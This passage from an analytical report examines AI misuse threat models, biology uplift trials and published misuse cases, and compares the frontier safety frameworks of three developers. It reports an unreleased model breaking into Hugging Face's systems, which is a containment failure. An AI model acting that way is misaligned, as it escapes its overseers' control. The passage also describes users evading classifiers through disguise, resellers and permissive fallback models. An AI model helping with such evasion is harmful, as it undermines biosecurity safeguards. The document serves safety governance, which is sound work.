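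The evidence on priorities is less direct. For *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) surveyed 54 specialists between July 2025 and March 2026, well after the reassuring studies of 2024. Of the respondents, 78% named election interference by deepfake video among the most urgent risks, and 46% named non-consensual deepfake imagery. Disinformation specialists may think of elections first, and only about 12% of those the team contacted replied. Still, nearly half of them named sexual imagery, so the gap reflects how respondents ranked the risks rather than whether they had thought of them.

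Assessments that focus on catastrophes produce a similar ranking by design. If they include only harms that could injure thousands of people in a single event, they will always exclude sexual images and romance fraud, which affect one person at a time. The total number of people affected can still be large, as the 25,000 people contacted in two weeks suggest.

A developer can tell which mistake it made by checking its own dated threat models. If they didn't include the harm, the developer needs more sources of ideas, such as incident databases and groups that support victims. If they included the harm but nobody tested for it, the developer should rank risks by expected harm per year as well as by the worst single event, and give each ranking its own share of the testing budget.

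## When the people misusing a model are not the ones predicted: biology

A developer that checks its old threat models may find that it predicted the right harm but the wrong people. Adjusting the numbers in those models will not fix this, because each number applies to a particular kind of actor. Biology is the clearest example so far. Developers designed their early safeguards around a novice who wants to make a known weapon, but the first cases a provider published involved working scientists.

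### The novice who wants a known weapon

In 2025, developers released some models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models could help novices cause biological harm. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company concentrated on biology because a virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and because materials and equipment had become cheaper and easier to get.

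In this threat model, the actor has some education but no specialist skill and wants to recreate a known dangerous pathogen. The internet gives such a person contradictory information and no help when something goes wrong, but a capable model could keep helping them. AI therefore raises both the number of people who could make a serious attempt and their chance of success. A classifier that blocks a narrow class of weapons information is a sensible response.

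Anthropic called this "far from the only scenario" and acknowledged that governments know more about the plans of hostile groups, but it built its main tests and filters around the novice.

### What studies of novices found

Models' exam results gave developers reason to worry. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But an exam score doesn't show whether a beginner can use the answers, so researchers began to run trials with people.

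In Anthropic's planning trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to the plans written with Claude 4 models and found fewer critical errors in them. A similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Those with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The models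 often did better alone than the novices did using them. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards.

Laboratory work is a harder test because it requires manual skill and judgement that are difficult to put into words. Anthropic's first laboratory trial, in 2024, had eight participants and found no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, including those without Claude.

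A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus. They worked without a teacher for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models, with safety classifiers switched off. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

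Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the team tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

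So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The team also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to find. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices often cannot tell when a model is wrong.

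A small trial published in November 2026 used newer models. Reflection, an AI company, asked 20 novices to write a laboratory plan for a dangerous virus, half using its Beam model and half using Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The company concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The zeros suggest that most participants made no progress, but the trial compared the two models with each other instead of with the internet. Groups of ten are also too small to show how often an unusually able novice would succeed.

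These studies measured different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing their uplift estimates directly. A fourfold gain in accuracy on written problems is compatible with a much smaller gain in laboratory work. The evidence up to late 2026 shows that AI helps novices a great deal with questions and plans, but that its help in a laboratory is modest or too uncertain to measure. However, the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so its success rates are already dated.

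### What the trials change in the forecast

An assessor can use the results directly in the existing threat model. Before seeing any results, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. The actual figure without AI was 6.6%, so the assessor should roughly halve the 12% estimate. In the pooled analysis, the ratio for the core tasks was 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The assessor should lower the ratio too, but keep a wide range, since the forecast ratio of 2.25 is still just inside the interval.

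This is parameter revision, in which the actor, purpose and steps stay the same and only the quantities change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters similarly revised their own estimates. The range of their forecasts of biological risk narrowed after they learned the results and saw each other's estimates. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently did not expect the risk to rise in proportion to laboratory skill, and a lack of that skill is only one of the obstacles a would-be attacker faces.

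### Five cases from September 2026

Anthropic's September report described five biology projects in which people used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence about its own platform. The users were working scientists, and most of the projects had links to state institutions. They disguised their identity or location, in most cases to use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

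All the research was dual-use, meaning that it could serve medicine or weapons. The classifiers treated the five projects very differently.

| Project | Who was behind it | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to give the chikungunya virus new properties | Virologists, with the work planned at a military research institute | Blocked every exchange about the application |
| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher with a credible institutional background | Blocked high-risk work on stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest class |
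| Grant application on how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | A state-associated laboratory, through a reseller | Let it pass, and Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| Catalogue and redesign of animal venoms, with painkillers as one aim | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Let it pass largely unimpeded, "by design" |
| Computer redesign of toxins, mostly described as medical | A researcher in a national programme | Let it pass largely unimpeded, "by design" |

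The research continued despite the block on the chikungunya application. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its operator returned within days of being banned. The platform then used more permissive models for requests that Claude would have refused. Claude later helped edit some of the project's written work, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

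In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the weak models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that the uplift was limited. It believes a stronger model would have contributed substantially more. The filter seems to have worked here, although the researcher still got weeks of assistance.

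The smallpox-related application passed because it focused on weakening a virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would also help someone trying to preserve or strengthen the virus's defences.

The venom and toxin projects are the best evidence that the original threat model was incomplete. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep information about known, catastrophic weapons away from novices. These users were experts working on new compounds, so the classifier worked as intended and did not block them. Making it more accurate at its original task would not have changed that. The company eventually banned both accounts under a rule unrelated to biology, for using Claude from an unsupported country.

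Press accounts blurred these differences. The word "blocked" in the headline of Volz's article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, fits the later bans better than the filters, which let three of the five projects through. Volz reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 as potentially concerning. But fewer than half had notable dual-use potential, and even those may have had nothing to do with weapons.

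### Weapons work or ordinary science

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It says the cases are evidence that researchers linked to certain states seek out its models for sensitive work, but do not show an imminent threat. It withheld the names of people, institutions and countries, and some biological details.

Scientists and security specialists disagreed about what the cases meant. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* recounts a *Science* article in which the biologist Kristian Andersen called the work "just basic research". Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, said that nobody could determine from the report whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He would judge that from the researchers' publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence that the country had such a programme. Kevin Esvelt of MIT agreed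 that the cases did not point to an imminent attack but was very worried about what AI could add to advanced biology.

Wain-Hobson objects that none of the people interviewed mentioned the disguises, which he considers out of character for conscientious researchers. This is not a strong argument, because anyone who wants to use Claude in a country where Anthropic does not sell it has to conceal their location, whether they are working on a weapon or a vaccine.

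The value of a clue depends on how much more often it appears in weapons work than in ordinary science:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the clue in weapons work ÷ chance of the clue in ordinary science)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 20 sensitive projects at these institutions serves a weapons programme, which gives odds of 1 to 19. If nearly everyone there disguises their location, the ratio in brackets is about 1 and the disguise barely changes the odds. A link to a military institute is more informative. If 60% of weapons projects have one and 15% of the others do, the ratio is 4. The odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%, which is high enough to justify an investigation but far too low to support an accusation.

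In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to describe the toxins and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. This is more suspicious than hiding a location, though scientists also keep unpublished results from rivals.

A scientist with good intentions can still contribute to a weapon without knowing it. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The example does not show that any of the five cases involved such a contribution. Innocent-looking work also should not count as a sign of a hidden programme, because then no observation could clear anyone.

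How much AI contributed is also uncertain. The retired virologist Marc Eloit, whom Wain-Hobson quotes, had seen nothing in the cases that scientists could not have done without AI. But he thought AI made such methods accessible to more people and might help discover new ones.

### Why the novice forecast survives

All five cases involved scientists, but this does not show that novices were absent. A novice who asks openly for a known weapon should trigger the classifier at once and leave investigators little to follow. Anthropic also prefers to publish novel cases, which favours unexpected users over the novices who were predicted. Its 30-day search covered only activity linked to state institutions, so it could not have found a lone amateur. The biology section of the report does not say how many requests from novices the filters refused.

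The cases show that some users are trained scientists in state-backed research, but not how many. A developer should therefore keep its threat model for novices and write a second one for this group.

Raising a number in the novice model would not make it fit these scientists, because a novice mainly lacks skill, and they already have skill, colleagues and laboratories. AI mostly saves them time or suggests ideas. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate estimates of uplift for lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states. States may gain proportionally less because they are already highly capable, but a small improvement for them can still matter more than a larger one for other actors.

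An invented example shows why. Suppose 1,000 novices try to make a dangerous pathogen each year, and AI doubles each one's chance of success from 0.001% to 0.002%. The expected number of successes rises by 0.01 a year. Now suppose five state programmes each have a 20% chance of making one, and AI raises it to 22%. The expected number rises by 0.1, ten times as much, although AI increased each programme's chance by only a tenth.

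However, a state laboratory's success doesn't cause the same expected harm as a novice's. The novice in the threat model wants to release the pathogen, while a state laboratory may only want to study it or keep it in reserve. The threat model for state laboratories therefore also has to include the chance that a dangerous result leads to a release, whether through a decision, a theft or an accident. If that chance were 1%, the additional risk from the state programmes would be 0.001 releases a year, a tenth of the novices' contribution. Assessors know very little about this chance and are unlikely to learn it from a provider's records.

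There is also less evidence about the uplift itself for experts than for novices. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that only Anthropic runs uplift trials with experts in biology, and that outsiders cannot replicate them. The second threat model therefore starts with wider ranges than the first.

### The argument for trusted access

Anthropic argues from these cases that filters alone cannot control the most advanced biological capabilities. A classifier examines what someone asks, but in technical dual-use work a drug researcher and a weapons researcher may ask the same question, so the filter has to allow it for both or block it for both. A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because the text doesn't show which of them is asking.

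The company concludes that it can safely offer these capabilities only through trusted access, which means checking who users are and where they work. It also wants to keep enough data to detect misuse by people who pass the checks. Filters would still block the most dangerous content.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes what happens without such a system. Anthropic found in its own assessments that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, so at launch it blocked almost all biology questions on the model and sent them to the less capable Opus 5. A later update narrowed the filter but still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Some of this work is plainly beneficial. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic now runs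 a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards.

#### Scientific freedom

Trusted access gives a company power over which research gets the best tools. One academic quoted in the Science article worried that firms such as Anthropic can decide a type of research is dangerous and shut it down. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* argues more broadly that only data and careful study, not imagined catastrophes, can justify restrictions. It adds that, because of Chinese models, any restriction would only cause a delay of less than a year.

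The five cases partly address this complaint because they are real observations and show that the demand exists. But they contain no evidence of harm, while a scientist whose work is blocked is definitely worse off. The chikungunya case gives some support to the point about other models, since the platform sent refused requests elsewhere. A delay can still be useful if defenders use the time, but a developer should not count it as prevention.

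#### Exclusion by country

A programme limited to the countries Anthropic currently supports would leave out most of the people in these cases, as well as the ordinary civilian scientists who made up most of the 35 research efforts. Those scientists would have to do without the model, use another one or continue in disguise. If they continued in disguise, the company would be no better at telling them from weapons researchers than it is now.

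Admitting these scientists after checks would make their work visible, but the checks might not reveal much, because a researcher at a state laboratory can have a real post, a real publication record and a plausible medical project. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective. Identity checks work best against novices and impostors, but if a state programme uses genuine scientists, the checks mainly create a record that investigators can examine later.

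#### Outside verification

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the names, because publishing them could expose scientists to harm. But without the names, outsiders cannot carry out the checks that Koblentz described. The company also has a commercial interest in the field. It has its own biology laboratory and bought the biotechnology firm Coefficient Bio for about $400 million, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). Under trusted access, it would decide which other drug researchers can use its strongest models. Its commercial interest is a reason for someone else to review both the cases and the access decisions, though it doesn't make Anthropic's evidence false.

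Others object that the arrangement is voluntary. US Representative Greg Casar, quoted by Common Dreams, complained that the country was counting on AI corporations to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, also points out that there are no legal guardrails. An independent reviewer who sees the identities in confidence could satisfy both these critics and those who fear that companies have too much control. Scientists whom a company turns away could appeal to the same reviewer.

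### Adjusting a number, adding a scenario or replacing the model

Biology suggests a procedure for a developer that receives evidence it did not expect.

1. **Fit the case to the existing threat model.** Compare the actor, purpose, steps, harm and contribution of AI with what the developer wrote down before.
2. **If everything fits, adjust the numbers.** The novice trials belong here, because they measured a success rate that the threat model already contained.
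3. **If something does not fit, try to describe the case with different numbers.** A developer could call a professional virologist an extremely skilled novice, but then the word would no longer mean anything.
4. **Check whether the difference affects a decision.** A new kind of actor who needs the same safeguards may deserve only a note. The venom and toxin researchers need more, because the existing filter let them through on purpose.
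5. **Add a scenario if the difference matters.** One well-documented case is enough, since an extra scenario costs little more than analysts' time. Expensive restrictions need evidence of how common or harmful the misuse is.
6. **Replace the old model only if evidence counts against it directly.** New cases of another kind do not. The developer needs a search that would have found the predicted actors and did not, or an experiment in which a necessary step failed.

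The encryption forecast of the 1980s would have met the last test if investigators had looked carefully for Soviet intruders who used public code and found none. The novice forecast has not met it. Before abandoning that forecast, a developer would want to see large laboratory trials in which current models, without safeguards, gave novices no meaningful help. If random audits found almost no novices trying to get such help, that would be a separate reason to lower the estimate, but not to drop the scenario, because a better model could attract new people.

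The added scenario also needs conditions that could prove it wrong. The entries below are illustrative.

| Entry | Scientists in state-backed research |
|---|---|
| Actor | Trained researchers with laboratories and institutional support |
| What AI changes | It speeds up planning, analysis and design |
| Added quantity | Chance that a dangerous result leads to a deliberate or accidental release |
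| Raises the estimate | Independent reviewers connect a project to a weapons programme, or trials show large uplift for experts |
| Lowers the estimate | Reviewers who know the identities find that the projects match openly published civilian work |
| Overturns the scenario | Repeated expert trials with strong models show no gain in speed or quality |
| Changes nothing | More researchers who hide their location but show no other warning sign |

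## Turning findings into changed safeguards, tests and thresholds

A new threat model, such as one for state-backed scientists, makes misuse harder only when someone uses it to change a filter, a test, an access rule or a release policy. These changes can take from minutes to a year, and they require different decision-makers and different amounts of evidence.

### Six responses, from fastest to slowest

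Suppose an investigator finds a ransomware crew whose AI agents search breached networks in a way that no classifier detects. Banning the crew's accounts stops only that crew on that service, while retraining the classifier affects everyone who works the same way. The developer can also write a new evaluation to measure how well its next model performs the task, and restrict the capability to verified security professionals. It may also have to revise its threat model for ransomware, or the threshold at which its framework requires stronger safeguards.

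The times below are rough, and the last column is a proposal.

| Response | Usual time | Who decides | Evidence that should suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban an account | Minutes to days | Investigators or enforcement staff | One clear violation, with a right of appeal |
| Retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | The safeguards team | A pattern across several accounts, or one bypass that exposes a severe harm |
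| Add an evaluation | Weeks | The team that tests models | One credible case that involves a skill nobody tests |
| Restrict access | Weeks to months | Senior executives | Signs that harmful and legitimate users send the same requests |
| Revise a threat model | Weeks to months | Risk assessors and whoever approves their work | One well-documented case to add a scenario, direct contrary evidence to remove one |
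| Change a threshold | Months to a year | Executives and the board | Several independent kinds of evidence, checked by an outsider |

A change should require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. A wrongly banned user can appeal within days, but a threshold that is too high may leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards until the next annual review. One case is enough to justify a new evaluation, because it takes few resources and restricts nobody.

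Retraining a filter used to be slow partly because the developer had to check that the new version was hard to get round. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reports that an automated red-teaming system can now do much of this checking. The company compared the system with people who competed for rewards to break its biological classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system matched or beat the best human entry every time. It took one or two days, while the competitions took weeks or months.

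### What the three frameworks require

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the threat models, the evidence about the company's models, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. A report can include evidence of misuse, but the policy does not specifically require it. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it has a significantly more capable or riskier model, but discovering a new kind of misuse does not trigger one.

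Anthropic may strengthen or weaken most safeguards if it reports the change and tries not to raise the risk significantly. It has promised to keep its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first generation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board must approve changes to the policy itself, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

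OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the clearest duty to act on evidence from use. If the company finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it must check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. This duty doesn't clearly cover misuse that no safeguard was meant to stop, such as the venom and toxin research that Anthropic's filters let through by design.

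OpenAI may lower a required safeguard only if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Having seen little misuse is not a ground for lowering a safeguard. According to a footnote, new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards even when the harm has never happened. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves threat models and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

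Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most explicit about how past misuse should affect safeguards. Safeguards must be stronger if data suggest that people are likely to attempt misuse, and "would not have to be so strong" if attempts seem unlikely. But the company says only that it "may" update its assessments after monitoring a released model. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

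| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company review evidence gathered after release? | Partly: reports must cover changed safeguards and relevant evidence, but not misuse specifically | Yes, when there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing | It aims to learn from monitoring, and "may" update its assessments |
| How often? | Every three to six months | Framework at least yearly, safeguards when evidence of failure appears | Framework at least yearly, sooner if its adequacy is in doubt |
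| Can the evidence raise a safeguard? | Yes, but no event obliges it to | Yes, after a review | Yes, if attempted misuse looks likely |
| Can it lower one? | Yes, with disclosure, but not below the minimum for known chemical and biological weapons | Not through low misuse alone; the stated ground is another developer's weaker safeguards | Yes, if attempted misuse looks unlikely |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board for policy changes | Chief executive or delegate, subject to the board | Internal governance bodies that the framework does not name |

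None of the three specifies how many incidents would require the company to act. Google DeepMind's rule is sensible in principle, but it depends heavily on the share of misuse a provider detects, because one that detects little could conclude that weaker safeguards are enough.

OpenAI covers additional legal requirements in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under EU rules, the company has committed to reconsidering its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

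The frameworks also cover only part of what misuse investigators find. OpenAI limits its framework to harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it removed persuasion in 2025. Evidence of influence operations can therefore change the company's other policies but not a threshold in this framework.

### Tightening safeguards after the cyber study

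Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts led it to change how it detects misuse. Guru and colleagues report that the number of techniques an account used had proved a weak warning sign, so the company expanded its classifiers and other detectors to look for the particular techniques that high-scoring accounts had in common. It also began to develop detectors for behaviour that has no code in MITRE ATT&CK, such as an AI agent choosing its own next target inside a network.

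On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks some requests as they arrive, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender go through the Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals continue their work. This is a good division. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to build ransomware, so a filter can block it for everyone. But security firms routinely test networks for weaknesses, so Anthropic needs to know who is asking for help with that.

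Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold for the study to change. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. OpenAI has cyber thresholds, and in September 2026 it gave its Astra model the highest rating, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the rating followed evaluations of what the model could do rather than evidence of misuse.

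The number of bans is a poor measure of whether Anthropic's changes worked, because it also depends on the share of misuse the company detects. A more useful measure is how far attackers get before the company notices them. If Anthropic used to catch them while they were copying a victim's files and now catches them while they are writing the malware, its safeguards have improved, whether the number of bans rises or falls.

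### Loosening the biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Evidence can also show that a safeguard is too strict, as with the filter that blocked almost all biology questions on Claude Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic expected this to frustrate people, but refining the filter first would have delayed the whole model's release by weeks or months.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower filter. Its staff had rewritten the rules that define which questions are harmless, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In tests, the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Users can now ask Fable 5 to explain a laboratory result or a set of symptoms, though the filter still covers professional research.

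Anthropic justified loosening the filter by citing tests and experts' comments showing that it was blocking harmless questions, rather than by saying that it had seen little misuse. This is a much safer reason to loosen a safeguard, because the company can check it directly by reading a sample of blocked questions. Harmful requests that a filter misses are harder to count, because nothing distinguishes them from the other requests it lets through.

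A developer should still measure both how often a filter blocks harmless questions and how often it misses harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old filter blocks 10,000 harmless questions a day and misses one in 100 harmful ones, while the new filter blocks 1,500 and misses three in 100. The new filter blocks 85% fewer harmless questions but lets through three times as many harmful ones. That may be acceptable for minor harms but unacceptable for biological weapons. Anthropic gave a figure for the improvement, but said only that the new filter would "generally" catch harmful and dual-use research.

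### The 133 million exchanges without filters

A week later, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its biological filters had not been running everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure.

AI companies pay contractors to chat with their models and rate the answers, which helps train the models. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms these contractors used. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges, so nobody received a warning. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside firms that vetted these people could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

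Any claim that Anthropic had seen little biological misuse during those eleven months therefore covered only the traffic that it was watching. Suppose its classifiers caught 80% of biological misuse elsewhere and none on these platforms. The overall detection share depends on where the misuse took place:

Overall detection share = 80% × (1 − share of misuse on the unfiltered platforms)

If 5% of the misuse took place on these platforms, the overall share falls only to 76%. If half of it did, the share falls to 40%, and the upper bound on undetected misuse doubles. The platforms' share of all traffic isn't a reliable guide to their share of misuse, because someone who wanted a model without filters had a reason to use them. Anthropic acknowledged that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

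Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could review them retrospectively. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message a person had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither source. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

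This is useful evidence, and much better than the original silence. But red-teaming is also the best cover for a hostile contractor, who could ask for dangerous information as part of the job. The 30 transcripts read so far showed no misuse, but up to about a tenth of all 378, or roughly 35, could still contain it. Reading the remaining 348 would take a few people a few days. Anthropic could also hide known harmful conversations among the transcripts and count how many the model flags, to estimate how many real ones it missed.

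Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. It still corrected its February Risk Report, which had not considered these platforms, and raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also said that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. An assessor should therefore lower the estimated detection share for every route to the model, not only this one.

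In another failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic discovered this after an outsider's tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so almost all of the delay was in detecting it.

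A developer can shorten that delay by listing every route people use to reach a model, including those for contractors, staff and business customers, and sending a known harmful request through each one every week. If a request sets off no alarm, the filter isn't running on that route. This test would probably have exposed the gap on the feedback platforms within days.

### How the response goes wrong

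Bans are quick to impose and easy to count, so a company can mistake them for a solution. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya project returned within days of a ban. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. This should speed up detection and bans, but it will not by itself speed up slower responses such as revising threat models, which may fall further behind. A company could keep each case open until someone has recorded what changed at each slower step, or why nothing needed to change.

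#### Recent incidents and rare risks

A vivid incident can also dominate a company's safety work. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was a containment failure, not misuse by a person, but it shows how much one event can change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, a longer delay to its largest planned training run, and new monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

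The response was reasonable, especially as early evidence suggested that the Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. But a biological attack that has never happened leaves no incident like July's to respond to. If developers set testing budgets according to past incidents, the rarest and most severe harms will always be underfunded. A developer can protect against this by reserving part of its testing budget for those harms and reducing that part only when evidence about them justifies it.

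#### Commercial pressure

At all three companies, the people who make the final decision also benefit from releasing the model. OpenAI's leaders can decide without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, but it had not done so by mid-August 2026, according to The Next Web.

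Anthropic asked a Claude model to compare part of its draft report with internal messages and documents. The model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair and said it would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but published the report anyway. The model had access to records that outsiders lack, but a company's own model is not an independent reviewer.

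Companies sometimes act against their short-term interests despite this pressure. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders can't tell how often companies decide the other way.

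#### Thresholds that move

In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. In August, the company reported that its models did not meet the new threshold but might give relevant threat actors significant uplift, which suggests that they might have met the old one.

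The wording matters because crossing the threshold would oblige Anthropic to extend its strongest protections to more uses, which might include expert work on new toxins. The company says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. That claim has some merit, since "significantly help" is vague and the new version describes a particular team and obstacle. But when a company rewrites a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders cannot tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

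OpenAI has a similar problem with timing. In 2025 it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra might have reached that level, and 11 days later it announced changes to the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of the company's main security document. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. The framework did not define adequate safeguards, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI complied.

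Developers can also revise their testing deadlines and what they commit to do if safeguards fall short. Anthropic's policy history (2026) records that in 2024 the company finished a round of evaluations three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed tests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

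### Triggers set in advance

A trigger is a rule, written before the evidence arrives, that links an observation to a response and a deadline. OpenAI introduced one after the Hugging Face incident. If its monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are alerted. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, even if they are still unsure. Without this rule, the teams might spend days debating whether the evidence was strong enough to interrupt expensive work.

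Misuse usually develops more slowly, so many triggers will depend on counts. The developer has to choose a threshold that the count will seldom reach by chance alone. Suppose the developer expects to detect two serious attempts of a certain kind per quarter, and the attempts are independent. The table shows how likely different triggers would be to go off in a quarter if the true rate had not changed, and in the first quarter after it tripled.

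| Attempts that set off the trigger | Chance of a false alarm per quarter | Chance of noticing a tripled rate in the first quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 85% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 71% |
| 6 or more | 2% | 55% |

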